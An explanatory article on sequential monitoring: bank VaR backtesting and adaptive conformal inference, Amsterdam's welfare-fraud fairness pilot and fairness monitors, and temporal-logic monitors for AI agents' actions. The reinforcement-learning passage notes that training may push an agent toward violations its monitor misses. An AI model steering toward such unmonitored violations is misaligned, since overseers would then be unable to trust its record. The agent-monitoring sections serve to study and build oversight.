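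Four exceptions on alternate days also give 0.13, because the test compares each day only with the day before. Later tests use longer lags or the time between exceptions. If the days are independent, these gaps should follow a geometric distribution, like the number of coin tosses between heads. However, with only a handful of exceptions a year, there is very little data for any of these tests.

### What supervisors did in March 2020

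The market crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic caused exceptions at many banks at once. In *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, a Federal Reserve note, Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) report that without intervention the exceptions would have raised US banks' market-risk capital requirements by US$3.3bn. Regulators first capped each bank's multiplier at its earlier value, and later excluded the exceptions that occurred in a period beginning on 6 March 2020.

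The regulators reasoned that the exceptions may have reflected unusual markets rather than poor models. The OCC, which supervises national banks in the US, asks in its guidance whether there has been a "regime shift", such as an abnormal change in interest rates, a major political event or a natural disaster.

British supervisors kept the exceptions in the count but offset their effect. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) explains that an automatic increase could make capital requirements procyclical, rising in a crisis, when banks find it hardest to meet them. Under the offset, a bank could reduce the capital it held for risks outside its VaR model by the amount the new exceptions had added. In the Bank of England's example, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4, which increases the VaR-based requirement from 1,000 to 1,333.3. The bank then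 cuts its capital for risks outside the model from 400 to 66.7, so its total stays at 1,400.

Supervisors have a strong case for intervening in the timing of capital increases. When many banks have exceptions on the same days, those exceptions are not independent evidence against each bank's model, and the binomial error rates no longer apply. But a model that fails whenever markets become volatile violates the independence condition, and a bank most needs its forecasts in a crisis. Excluding the exceptions removes the best evidence of that fault. Supervisors could instead keep them in the record and postpone the capital increase until markets calm down.

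### Feedback after every observation

A yearly count is also slow, since a model with 98% coverage takes a year, on average, to produce five exceptions. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) uses the same kind of daily indicator to correct a forecast after each observation.

Their method builds on conformal inference, a way to put a margin of error around any forecast. To cover 90% of outcomes, ordinary conformal inference sets the margin at the 90th percentile of past forecast errors. This works as long as the data are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information. Stock prices aren't exchangeable, because calm and volatile periods alternate.

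Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) therefore adjusts the percentile. Let α be the share of outcomes that should fall outside the interval, say 10%, and let α_t be the working value on day t. The margin on that day is the (1 − α_t) quantile of past errors, so a lower α_t means a wider interval. The indicator err_t is 1 if the outcome falls outside the interval and 0 if it falls inside. The update is

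α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

The step size γ determines how fast the interval adapts. With α at 10%, a miss lowers α_t by 0.9γ and a hit raises it by 0.1γ, so nine hits offset one miss.

Suppose γ is 0.05 and past errors are evenly spread from 0 to 100, so the margin is 100 × (1 − α_t). This example keeps the set of past errors fixed to simplify the arithmetic.

| Day | α_t | Margin | Actual forecast error | err_t | α_{t+1} |
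|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90.0 | 40 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5 | 95 | 1 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 94.0 | 97 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5 | 60 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98.0 | 30 | 0 | 0.025 |

If day 4 had brought a third miss, α_5 would have been −0.030. When α_t is negative, the method uses an interval that covers every possible outcome, so day 5 would have been a certain hit and α_t would have started to rise again. Since one update changes α_t by less than γ, α_t can never fall below −γ. Similarly, a value above 1 produces an empty interval and a certain miss, so α_t can never rise above 1 + γ.

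These limits lead to a guarantee about the long-run error rate. Adding up the updates from day 1 to day T gives

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ × (αT − number of misses)

and rearranging this gives

(number of misses)/T − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

In the example, two misses in five days make an error rate of 40%, which is 0.3 above the target, and the right-hand side is (0.100 − 0.025)/(0.05 × 5), also 0.3. Because α_{T+1} must lie between −γ and 1 + γ, the difference between the error rate and the target is at most

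(max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (γT)

This shrinks towards zero as T grows. The proof makes no assumption about the market or the quality of the forecast, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

The guarantee can take a long time to become useful, though. With the values in the example, the bound is 19/T, so the error rate is certain to be within one percentage point of the target after 1,900 days. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their tests because it kept α_t fairly stable. With that step size, the bound is 181/T, and the same certainty takes 18,100 trading days, or more than 70 years. The error rate usually comes close to the target much sooner, but this isn't guaranteed.

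A larger step shortens the wait but makes the interval less stable. Some later methods run several copies of ACI with different step sizes and combine them. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) describes two such methods, one of which has a guarantee that compares it with the best fixed step size.

### What a correct average can hide

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on forecasts of stock volatility with a target of 90% coverage. Over two-year windows, ACI's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as a sequence of independent random draws would. A version with a fixed α strayed much further, and for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed version failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The main comparison overstates ACI's usual benefit because they chose its four stocks from cases where the fixed version clearly failed. However, ACI also did well on the other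 eight stocks they examined.

Another test measured forecast errors by their absolute size instead of dividing each one by the predicted volatility. Coverage then swung much more widely around 90%, even though the long-run guarantee applies to both versions.

The guarantee doesn't prevent such swings because it applies only to the average. A forecaster could meet a 10% target exactly by using an interval that covers everything for nine days and an empty one on the tenth, but these forecasts would be useless. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) also notes that a correct long-run average does not ensure reliable coverage at any individual time. Gibbs and Candès do show that coverage is close to the target at a typical moment, but only if conditions change slowly and the data meet further assumptions.

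ACI would also have been procyclical in March 2020, since every miss widens the next interval. Its guarantee relies on intervals that cover every possible loss. No bank could hold enough capital for that, so a bank would have to cap the forecast, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Penalties in reinforcement learning

A similar update can train an AI agent to respect a constraint. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a limit, for example that no more than a share d of the agent's steps may violate a rule. A common approach subtracts a penalty of λ from the reward for every violation and adjusts λ after each round of training:

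λ_{k+1} = max{0, λ_k + η(v_k − d)}

Here v_k is the share of steps in round k that violate the rule, and η is the step size. Suppose that d is 5%, η is 2 and the penalty λ starts at 1. If 20% of the steps in the first round violate the rule, the penalty rises to 1.30. If the agent then cuts violations to 3%, the penalty falls to 1.26.

Summing the updates over K rounds shows that the average violation rate exceeds d by at most (λ_{K+1} − λ_1)/(ηK). This resembles the bound for ACI, but it is useful only if λ stays within limits, which the update does not ensure. ACI can always force a hit by widening its interval, whereas a higher penalty only discourages violations. If the agent can't find a way to comply, the violations and the penalty both continue. In practice v_k comes from a monitor, and violations it misses carry no penalty, so training may push the agent towards them.

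### Two improvements from 2026

ACI reacts in the same way to a near miss and a disaster. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". They use ACI to set the safety margin of a controller that steers a machine with unknown dynamics. A miss means that the controller's safety prediction was off by more than the margin, which may or may not take the machine outside its safe region. They replace err_t in the update with

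err_t × (1 + βc_t)

where c_t is the cost of the violation, from 0 to 1, and β sets how much the cost matters. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and β = 5, a harmless miss lowers the working value by 0.045, while a miss with a cost of 0.8 lowers it by 0.245. Under their assumptions, the long-run share of violations is at most α, and the average cost is at most α/β.

Wu and colleagues tested the method in four simulations. The table shows some of their results for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car has to climb out of a valley.

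| Method | α | Share of steps with a violation | Average cost | Task score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACI | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware ACI | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| Standard ACI | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |

At the same α, the cost-aware version cut violations by about three-quarters. But it counts each violation as more than one miss, so it is stricter overall. Standard ACI with an α of 0.01 did better on all three measures, which suggests that much of the improvement on this task came from a lower tolerance for misses rather than from accounting for severity. A different simulation gives better evidence for the cost-aware update. After a change in the system's dynamics, the cost-aware controller recovered after a single violation, while the standard one had ten over the same period.

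With a fixed step size, ACI changes its threshold after every observation, even if the data are stable and the threshold was already right. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proposes an alternative that uses the ordinary percentile of past errors and keeps a running total of misses minus the expected number. It intervenes only when the next outcome could push this total outside a permitted band. At the upper edge, it forces a hit by using an interval that covers every outcome, and at the lower edge it forces a miss by using an empty interval.

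The band must be wide enough to allow for chance. Even a perfect forecaster's running total fluctuates, with a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)T), which is 30 misses for a 10% target over 10,000 days. ACI with the values from the worked example keeps the total from straying by more than 19, so over such a period it often has to correct forecasts that were right. Basel's green zone does allow for chance. An accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions a year, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and up to four have no consequences.

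The method disagrees with a perfect forecaster on days when one is right and the other is wrong. The number of these disagreements grows in proportion to √T, and Gui and colleagues prove that a band whose width grows at least as fast as √T does not change that rate. A version of ACI with shrinking steps that gives the same guarantee as a √T band accumulates disagreements in proportion to T^0.75. Over 10,000 days, √T is 100 and T^0.75 is 1,000, although the actual counts also depend on constants. In their simulations of 250,000 steps, ACI accumulated disagreements faster than the method at all three band widths they tried.

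These results hold when the data's distribution never changes, but Gibbs and Candès designed ACI for data whose distribution changes. When markets shift, the percentile of all past errors adapts slowly, and the new method may have to rely on forced hits and misses to keep its total within the band. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the intervals informative then.

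## Group-level constraints and Amsterdam's welfare-screening pilot

A welfare office may have to treat applicants of different backgrounds equally when it decides whom to investigate. No single decision can show that it has broken this rule, because an office that investigates an innocent woman could have made the same mistake with a man. The violation appears only in the rates, for example if the office wrongly investigates 15% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants. As with a bank's risk model, a monitor has to collect many cases before it can raise a flag. But the bank's supervisor compares one rate with a known target, while a fairness monitor has to estimate two unknown rates and compare them.

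Let w_A be the share of all applicants in group A whom the office investigates without finding anything wrong, and w_B the same share in group B. A simple fairness rule limits the gap between them:

|w_A − w_B| ≤ δ

Here δ is the largest permitted gap. The monitor calculates the observed gap and a 95% confidence interval around it, and sets the indicator to 1 if the whole interval lies outside the permitted range.

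With 100 applicants in each group, a gap of five percentage points means little. Even if the office wrongly investigates 12.5% of both groups, chance alone produces an observed gap of at least five points about a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the monitor needs roughly this many applicants in each of two equal groups:

n = 7.85 × [w_A(1 − w_A) + w_B(1 − w_B)] / (|w_A − w_B| − δ)²

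| True rates | Permitted gap δ | Split between the groups | Applicants needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 10% | 0 | half and half | 1,366 |
| 15% and 10% | 0 | one in five belongs to the group with the 15% rate | 2,355 |
| 15% and 10% | 2 points | half and half | 3,794 |
| 12.5% and 10% | 0 | half and half | 5,008 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applicants. A small office may therefore need years to detect a difference that affects many people.

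### Smart Check and the choice of a rate

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model that selects welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025, republished from MIT Technology Review) reports that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (Trouw, 2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

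The two outlets investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the results and acknowledges that this arrangement required trust and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

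Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age. A flag could not lead directly to a rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged case merited an investigation, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision.

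The city also had to decide which rate the model should equalise. Lighthouse Reports illustrates the choice with the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of compliant applicants wrongly flagged (the FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
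| Share of flags that are wrong (1 − precision) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. Amsterdam chose the second measure, which corresponds to w in the rule above, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It argued that the last measure focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

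The measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in this dataset merited an investigation. If b is the base rate, then

share flagged = (1 − b) × FPR / (1 − precision)

If two groups have different base rates, no adjustment can give them the same false positive rate, the same precision and the same share of people flagged, unless the model never wrongly flags anyone. A more accurate model can still narrow several of these gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it writes that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

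### Bias in testing and the reweighting

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

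The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite bias, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

Part of the problem was probably the training data, which came from 3,400 past investigations and could contain the investigators' prejudices. The city therefore reweighted the data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had merited an investigation and less to non-Western applicants who had. It did the reverse for applicants who had not merited one.

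A standard formula for such weights multiplies the size of the group by the number of people with the outcome, then divides by the total number of cases and by the number of group members with the outcome. Suppose 270 of 600 Western applicants and 260 of 400 non-Western applicants merited an investigation.

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, merited an investigation | 270 | 1.18 | 318 |
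| Western, did not | 330 | 0.85 | 282 |
| Non-Western, merited an investigation | 260 | 0.82 | 212 |
| Non-Western, did not | 140 | 1.34 | 188 |

After weighting, 53% of each group merited an investigation, so features that merely indicate an applicant's nationality are less useful to the model. But the weights change the training data and don't control w directly, so they can't guarantee equal rates among future applicants.

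In the city's tests, the reweighting achieved its main purpose, as Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same rate of wrongful flags. The model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the reweighting did not remove the bias against men. It also widened the gap in FPR between parents and non-parents, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

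Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal rates for migrants as a whole could hide discrimination against smaller groups, such as migrant women. Such discrimination is hard to detect when subgroups are small. Five yes-or-no characteristics divide applicants into 32 subgroups, so a sample of 1,600 applicants would have an average of 50 people in each, far too few to detect a five-point gap.

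### What the live pilot showed

The city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The journalists report that the model flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding cases that merited investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged.

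The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The two accounts of accuracy are hard to reconcile. If the number of investigations rose and the share that found something barely changed, false positives must have increased. The journalists' version has more support because it comes from counts the city supplied, while the city's summary gives no numbers. However, what either side used for comparison is unclear. MIT Technology Review describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, which ruled out a direct comparison.

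The excess of flags probably arose because more than half of the training cases had merited an investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in practice. If half the training cases and 7% of real ones merit an investigation, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a probability of only about 9% under Elkan's correction for a changed base rate, described in the first section. Raising the threshold could have fixed the excess, as Lighthouse Reports points out, but the difference in base rates would not explain why the bias had changed direction.

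The two accounts may be compatible on bias, because the pilot was small. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, detecting that 22% relative difference with 80% probability would take about 6,400 applicants, four times the number in the pilot. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the pilot's roughly 1,600 applicants would be just enough. The observed reversal could therefore be partly or wholly due to chance, unless the rates were very high.

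In early November 2023 de Zwart recommended ending the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the pilot was stopped because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty.

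No pilot could have met that condition. With 800 people in each group and wrongful-flag rates of about 10%, the confidence interval extends roughly three percentage points either side of the observed gap. More data would narrow the interval but never reduce its width to zero. If the city had set a permitted gap δ in advance, the pilot could have produced a clear result.

### Whether the pilot was a failure

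Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the pilot a failure because the model was "both biased and ineffective". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, asked whether that money could have paid for staff to contact people in need. In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had called for an end to the project. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

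Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, was more positive and wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. The Pulitzer Center article also offers a favourable reading, in which the city tried the model cautiously, found that it did not work as well as hoped and stopped before it could harm more people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects to the city's return to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased.

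Smart Check failed by the city's own criteria, but the monitoring was fairly successful. Within months, it showed that the result from testing had not carried over to real applications, and someone with the authority to stop the project did so. Investigations during the pilot still had real negative consequences for applicants.

Berkers's objection is harder to answer. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same pattern the city had found among caseworkers. Stopping the model may therefore have done little for the people it treated unfairly. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in the human process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. Without regular measurements, nobody can tell whether the caseworkers violate the fairness rule.

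### Checking after every decision

Amsterdam completed its final evaluation at the end of 2023, after the pilot ended. A runtime fairness monitor would update its estimate of bias as each result arrived. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) describe such monitors for systems whose inner workings are unknown. They assume the system behaves like a Markov chain, in which the next event depends only on the current state. A user writes the fairness rule in a formal language, and after each event the monitor estimates the bias so far, with an error bound.

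In the simplest case, the monitor counts the applicants and wrongful investigations in each of two groups. Suppose the office has wrongly investigated 60 of 500 people in group A and 45 of 500 in group B, so the gap between their rates is 3.0 percentage points. If the office wrongly investigates a new applicant in group A, that group's rate becomes 61/501 and the gap rises to 3.2 points.

Checking a group-level constraint repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one time chosen in advance, but each additional check is another chance for error. If two groups have identical rates and an office tests for a gap at five evenly spaced times, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With 20 checks it is about 25%, and with unlimited checks a false alarm eventually becomes certain. Annual tests of bank models have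 a similar weakness.

Henzinger and colleagues therefore distinguish two types of error bound. A pointwise bound holds with the stated probability at each time separately. A uniform bound holds with that probability at all times together, so someone can check it after every decision and stop whenever they like, but the interval is wider.

An anytime-valid test gives the same protection to a yes-or-no indicator. One version works with pairs of applicants, one from each group, whose outcomes are known. It starts with M_0 = 1 and updates M after each pair:

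- If only the applicant from group A suffered a wrongful investigation, multiply M by 1.25.
- If only the applicant from group B did, multiply M by 0.75.
- Otherwise, leave M unchanged.

M behaves like the wealth of a gambler who always bets a quarter of it on group A being worse off. If group A's rate is no higher than group B's, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1. Then for any α between 0 and 1,

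P(M_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This is Ville's inequality. If the gambler stops on reaching 1/α, and q is the probability of ever getting there, then the expected wealth on stopping is at least q × 1/α. That expectation can't exceed 1, so q is at most α. With α at 5%, the monitor raises a flag when M reaches 20, for instance after 20 pairs in which only the applicant from group A was wronged and five in which only the applicant from group B was. The office can check after every pair indefinitely, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

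This test can take longer to detect a real gap than a single test run at a time chosen in advance. If the rates are 15% and 10%, it needs about 550 pairs on average and has an 80% chance of raising a flag within about 800 pairs. The single test, looking for a gap in the same direction, needs about 540 pairs for an 80% chance. To look for bias in both directions, the office can run two tests and raise each threshold to 40.

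The test also reacts slowly if a system starts out fair and becomes biased later. If both rates are 12.5% for the first 1,000 pairs, M typically falls to about 0.001. If the rates then change to 15% and 10%, the monitor needs around 1,800 more pairs to raise a flag. The office could restart the test every year, but it would have to divide the permitted 5% among the restarts to keep the overall guarantee. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) addresses systems whose bias changes over time.

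### People whom nobody investigates

All these monitors require data on which flags were wrong, and the office normally gets it only by investigating. In Amsterdam, applications without a flag went to ordinary benefits staff, who could still refer them but did not investigate them in depth. The city's chosen measure divides wrongful investigations by the number of applicants, so the city can calculate it without outcomes for people who were not investigated. The FPR and FNR require those outcomes, so to calculate both rates, Lighthouse Reports had to rely on caseworkers' judgement that an unflagged application needed no investigation.

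The same measure can be equal for two groups even when the office misses far more errors in one of them. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and the office investigates 100 people in each and finds nothing wrong with 60 of them. The rate of wrongful investigation is 6% in both groups. But if 20 unflagged applications in group A and 200 in group B contain errors, the office misses 33% of the errors in group A and 83% in group B. People in group B would then be more likely to receive too much money and fall into debt, which Smart Check was supposed to prevent.

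The office can estimate the missing outcomes by investigating a random sample of unflagged applicants. If it finds errors in five out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate among all unflagged applicants runs from about 2% to 11%. The other 95 people will have been investigated only to measure that rate. A paperwork review with no consequences for the applicant, like the one in Amsterdam's first test, would be less intrusive.

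The outcomes of actual investigations can be biased too. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups are flagged, and 50 in each group have made errors. If investigators find 45 of the errors in one group and 30 in the other, the monitor counts 55 wrongful flags in the first and 70 in the second, even though the true number is 50 in both. Amsterdam acknowledged that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

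### Fairness shields

A monitor only reports a gap, while a fairness shield changes some of the model's decisions before they become final, so that the gap is within the limit at the end of a set period. Suppose the model would flag 18 of 100 applicants in group A and 10 of 100 in group B, and the permitted gap in flag rates is five percentage points. The shield has to change at least three decisions, for example by cancelling three flags in group A or adding three in group B.

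If 40% of flags are correct, cancelling three flags misses 1.2 justified investigations on average. If 5% of unflagged applications contain errors, flagging three of them at random causes an average of 2.85 needless investigations. The shield can reduce this harm by changing the decisions whose scores are closest to the threshold. But applicants arrive one at a time, so the shield has to act without information about later applicants. It must compare the harm of changing the current decision with the expected harm of changing later ones, and intervene when waiting any longer could make the limit impossible to meet.

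A shield can guarantee a limit on the share of people flagged, because it can measure and control that share, but not on wrongful investigations, since nobody knows whether a flag is wrong until after the investigation.

Shields may also discriminate unlawfully, because they can cause a person to face an investigation, or avoid one, on the basis of nationality or gender. A Dutch study, *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far quantitative methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination. Meeting a numerical limit therefore does not establish that a system is lawful.

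### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. A system like Smart Check would very probably qualify. The Act divides monitoring duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, and a city that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

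- The system must automatically record events while it operates, and the deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan.
- The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.
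- The people who oversee the system must be able to override its output or stop it.
- The provider must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, generally within 15 days.

The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, no sample size and no false-alarm rate. The provider and deployer must choose these themselves, so a city could write a monitoring plan that formally complies but would take years to detect a five-point gap.

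These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems like Smart Check, but the Digital Omnibus, an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including welfare decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

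## Monitoring AI agents' sequences of actions against formal rules

An AI agent can break a rule about the order of its actions within a single run, even if it has permission for each action. Suppose a company lets an agent read customer records and send emails, but once the agent has read customer data, it must get approval before sending that data outside the company. A monitor can't apply this rule by looking at an email alone, because it also needs a record of whether the agent has read customer data and whether anyone has given approval since.

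### From a sentence to an automaton

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for rules about sequences of events. In this language, the company's rule is

□(read → (¬send W approve))

The box means "always", the arrow means "implies", ¬ means "not" and W means "weak until". After every read, the agent must not send anything outside until an approval comes, and if none ever comes, it must never send anything.

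Writing the formula settles questions that the sentence leaves open. One approval covers any number of emails until the agent next reads customer data, after which the agent needs a new approval. The formula also applies regardless of the email's content, so a monitor would flag an unapproved lunch invitation to a supplier if the agent had read a customer record earlier.

Software can translate such a formula into a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a few states and changes state when certain events happen. This automaton has three states and starts in "clear".

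| Current state | After a read | After an approval | After a send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | waiting | clear | clear |
| Waiting (data read, no approval since) | waiting | clear | violated |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. The next table runs the automaton over two short traces.

| Step | Trace A | State | Trace B | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
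| 1 | read | waiting | approve | clear |
| 2 | approve | clear | read | waiting |
| 3 | send | clear | send | violated |

Both traces contain the same three actions in different orders. The monitor doesn't need to store the whole trace, because the current state contains everything about the past that matters for this rule.

### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A monitor of an unfinished run can return one of three verdicts. The rule is violated if every possible continuation breaks it, and satisfied if no continuation can break it. Otherwise the verdict is undecided. For Trace B, the verdict is undecided for two steps and then violated. For Trace A, it is still undecided after all three steps, because the agent could read another record and send it without approval. The verdict becomes satisfied only if the run ends there.

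Which verdicts are possible depends on the rule:

- A rule that forbids something, such as the one about customer data, can be violated partway through a run but normally can't be satisfied until the end. Computer scientists call this a safety property.
- A rule that requires something to happen once, such as "someone reviews the report", can be satisfied partway through but violated only at the end.
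- "Every request eventually gets an answer" can't be decided either way while the run continues. A late answer may still arrive, and the next request may go unanswered.

A rule is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would settle whether the rule is satisfied or violated. The rule about answers is not monitorable for a system that never stops. Adding a deadline, such as "within ten actions", turns it into a safety property. Most agent tasks end, so a monitor can also judge the rule at the end of the run, but by then it is too late to prevent a violation.

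### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor decides from the steps so far, so if it stops one run, it must stop every run that begins with the same steps. Stopping is correct only if none of those runs could still have complied. The steps before the stop must also comply on their own. Such a monitor can enforce the customer data rule by stopping trace B just before the send. It can't enforce "every payment must be followed by a receipt", because stopping the run after a payment prevents the receipt.

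Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors that can also suppress actions and insert new ones. Such a monitor can enforce the receipt rule by holding back the payment until the agent has produced the receipt, then releasing both. This works only if the agent can produce the receipt without the result of the payment. If the receipt must contain the bank's transaction number, the agent and the monitor will wait for each other.

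### Monitoring after the first violation

Once the automaton for customer data enters the "violated" state, it never leaves, so it can't distinguish whether an agent has sent one unapproved email or fifty. Businesses had this problem long before AI agents, because people keep working after they break a rule, and sometimes they have a good reason to break it. *Monitoring Business Constraints with Linear Temporal Logic*, by Maggi, Montali and colleagues, gives the example of a hospital specialist who departs from procedure to save a life.

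Their monitor tracks each rule separately. It also distinguishes rules that are permanently violated from rules that are "possibly violated", meaning that they are broken at the moment but later events can still repair them. Their example is an investor with four rules:

- After choosing a low-risk investment, she must buy bonds.
- She may not both buy bonds and receive a high yield.
- After receiving money, she must invest it before receiving more.
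- She may receive a high yield only if she has bought stocks before.

| Event | Low risk, then bonds | Not both bonds and high yield | Invest before more money | Stocks before high yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives money | satisfied | satisfied | possibly violated | satisfied |
| Buys bonds | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Receives a high yield | satisfied | violated | satisfied | violated |
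| Receives money | satisfied | violated | possibly violated | violated |
| The case ends | satisfied | violated | violated | violated |

A single automaton for all four rules would enter a failure state at the third event and miss the uninvested money at the end. Maggi and colleagues avoid this by labelling each state of the combined automaton with the status of every rule. After a violation, the simplest of their three recovery strategies ignores the broken rule and keeps checking the others.

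The combined automaton can also detect conflicts that separate monitors miss. If the investor buys stocks, receives a high yield and then chooses a low-risk investment, one rule requires her to buy bonds and another forbids it. She hasn't permanently violated either rule yet, but she can no longer satisfy both.

Ignoring a rule once it has been broken makes less sense for customer data, since a second leak may be worse than the first. It is better to return the automaton to "waiting" after each flag, so that it flags every further email until someone approves.

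### AgentSpec and VIGIL

In AgentSpec, a rule language for AI agents by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, each rule has a trigger (the kind of action that activates the rule), a predicate (a condition to check) and an enforcement (the response). For the customer data rule, the trigger could be an attempt to send an email. The predicate would be true if the recipient is outside the company, the agent has read customer data, and it has not received approval since. The enforcement could be to ask a person. AgentSpec checks the rule only when the trigger occurs, so another part of the system has to record the read and the approval in a form that the predicate can use.

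Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, instead check each action against the whole trace so far. Their system is for skills, packages of instructions and scripts that agents load for particular tasks. Many skills come with written rules, but usually nothing enforces them. VIGIL works in three steps:

1. It converts the agent's tool calls into a list of events, each with an action, named arguments, an output and a status (success or failure).
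2. A language model translates the written rules into a formal policy language. The language has six standard forms, such as "A must come before B" and "after A, no C until B".
3. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, compares each rule with the events.

The customer data rule fits the form "after A, no C until B", where A is a read, C a send and B an approval. For trace B, the solver receives the facts that event 1 is an approval, event 2 a read and event 3 a send. For event 2, the rule adds the condition that an approval must come between the read and any later send. The solver reports that the facts and this condition can't all be true. It also returns a smallest set of conditions that conflicts with the facts, which here contains only the condition for event 2. VIGIL therefore identifies the read as the start of the violation,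 and the system running the agent blocks the pending email.

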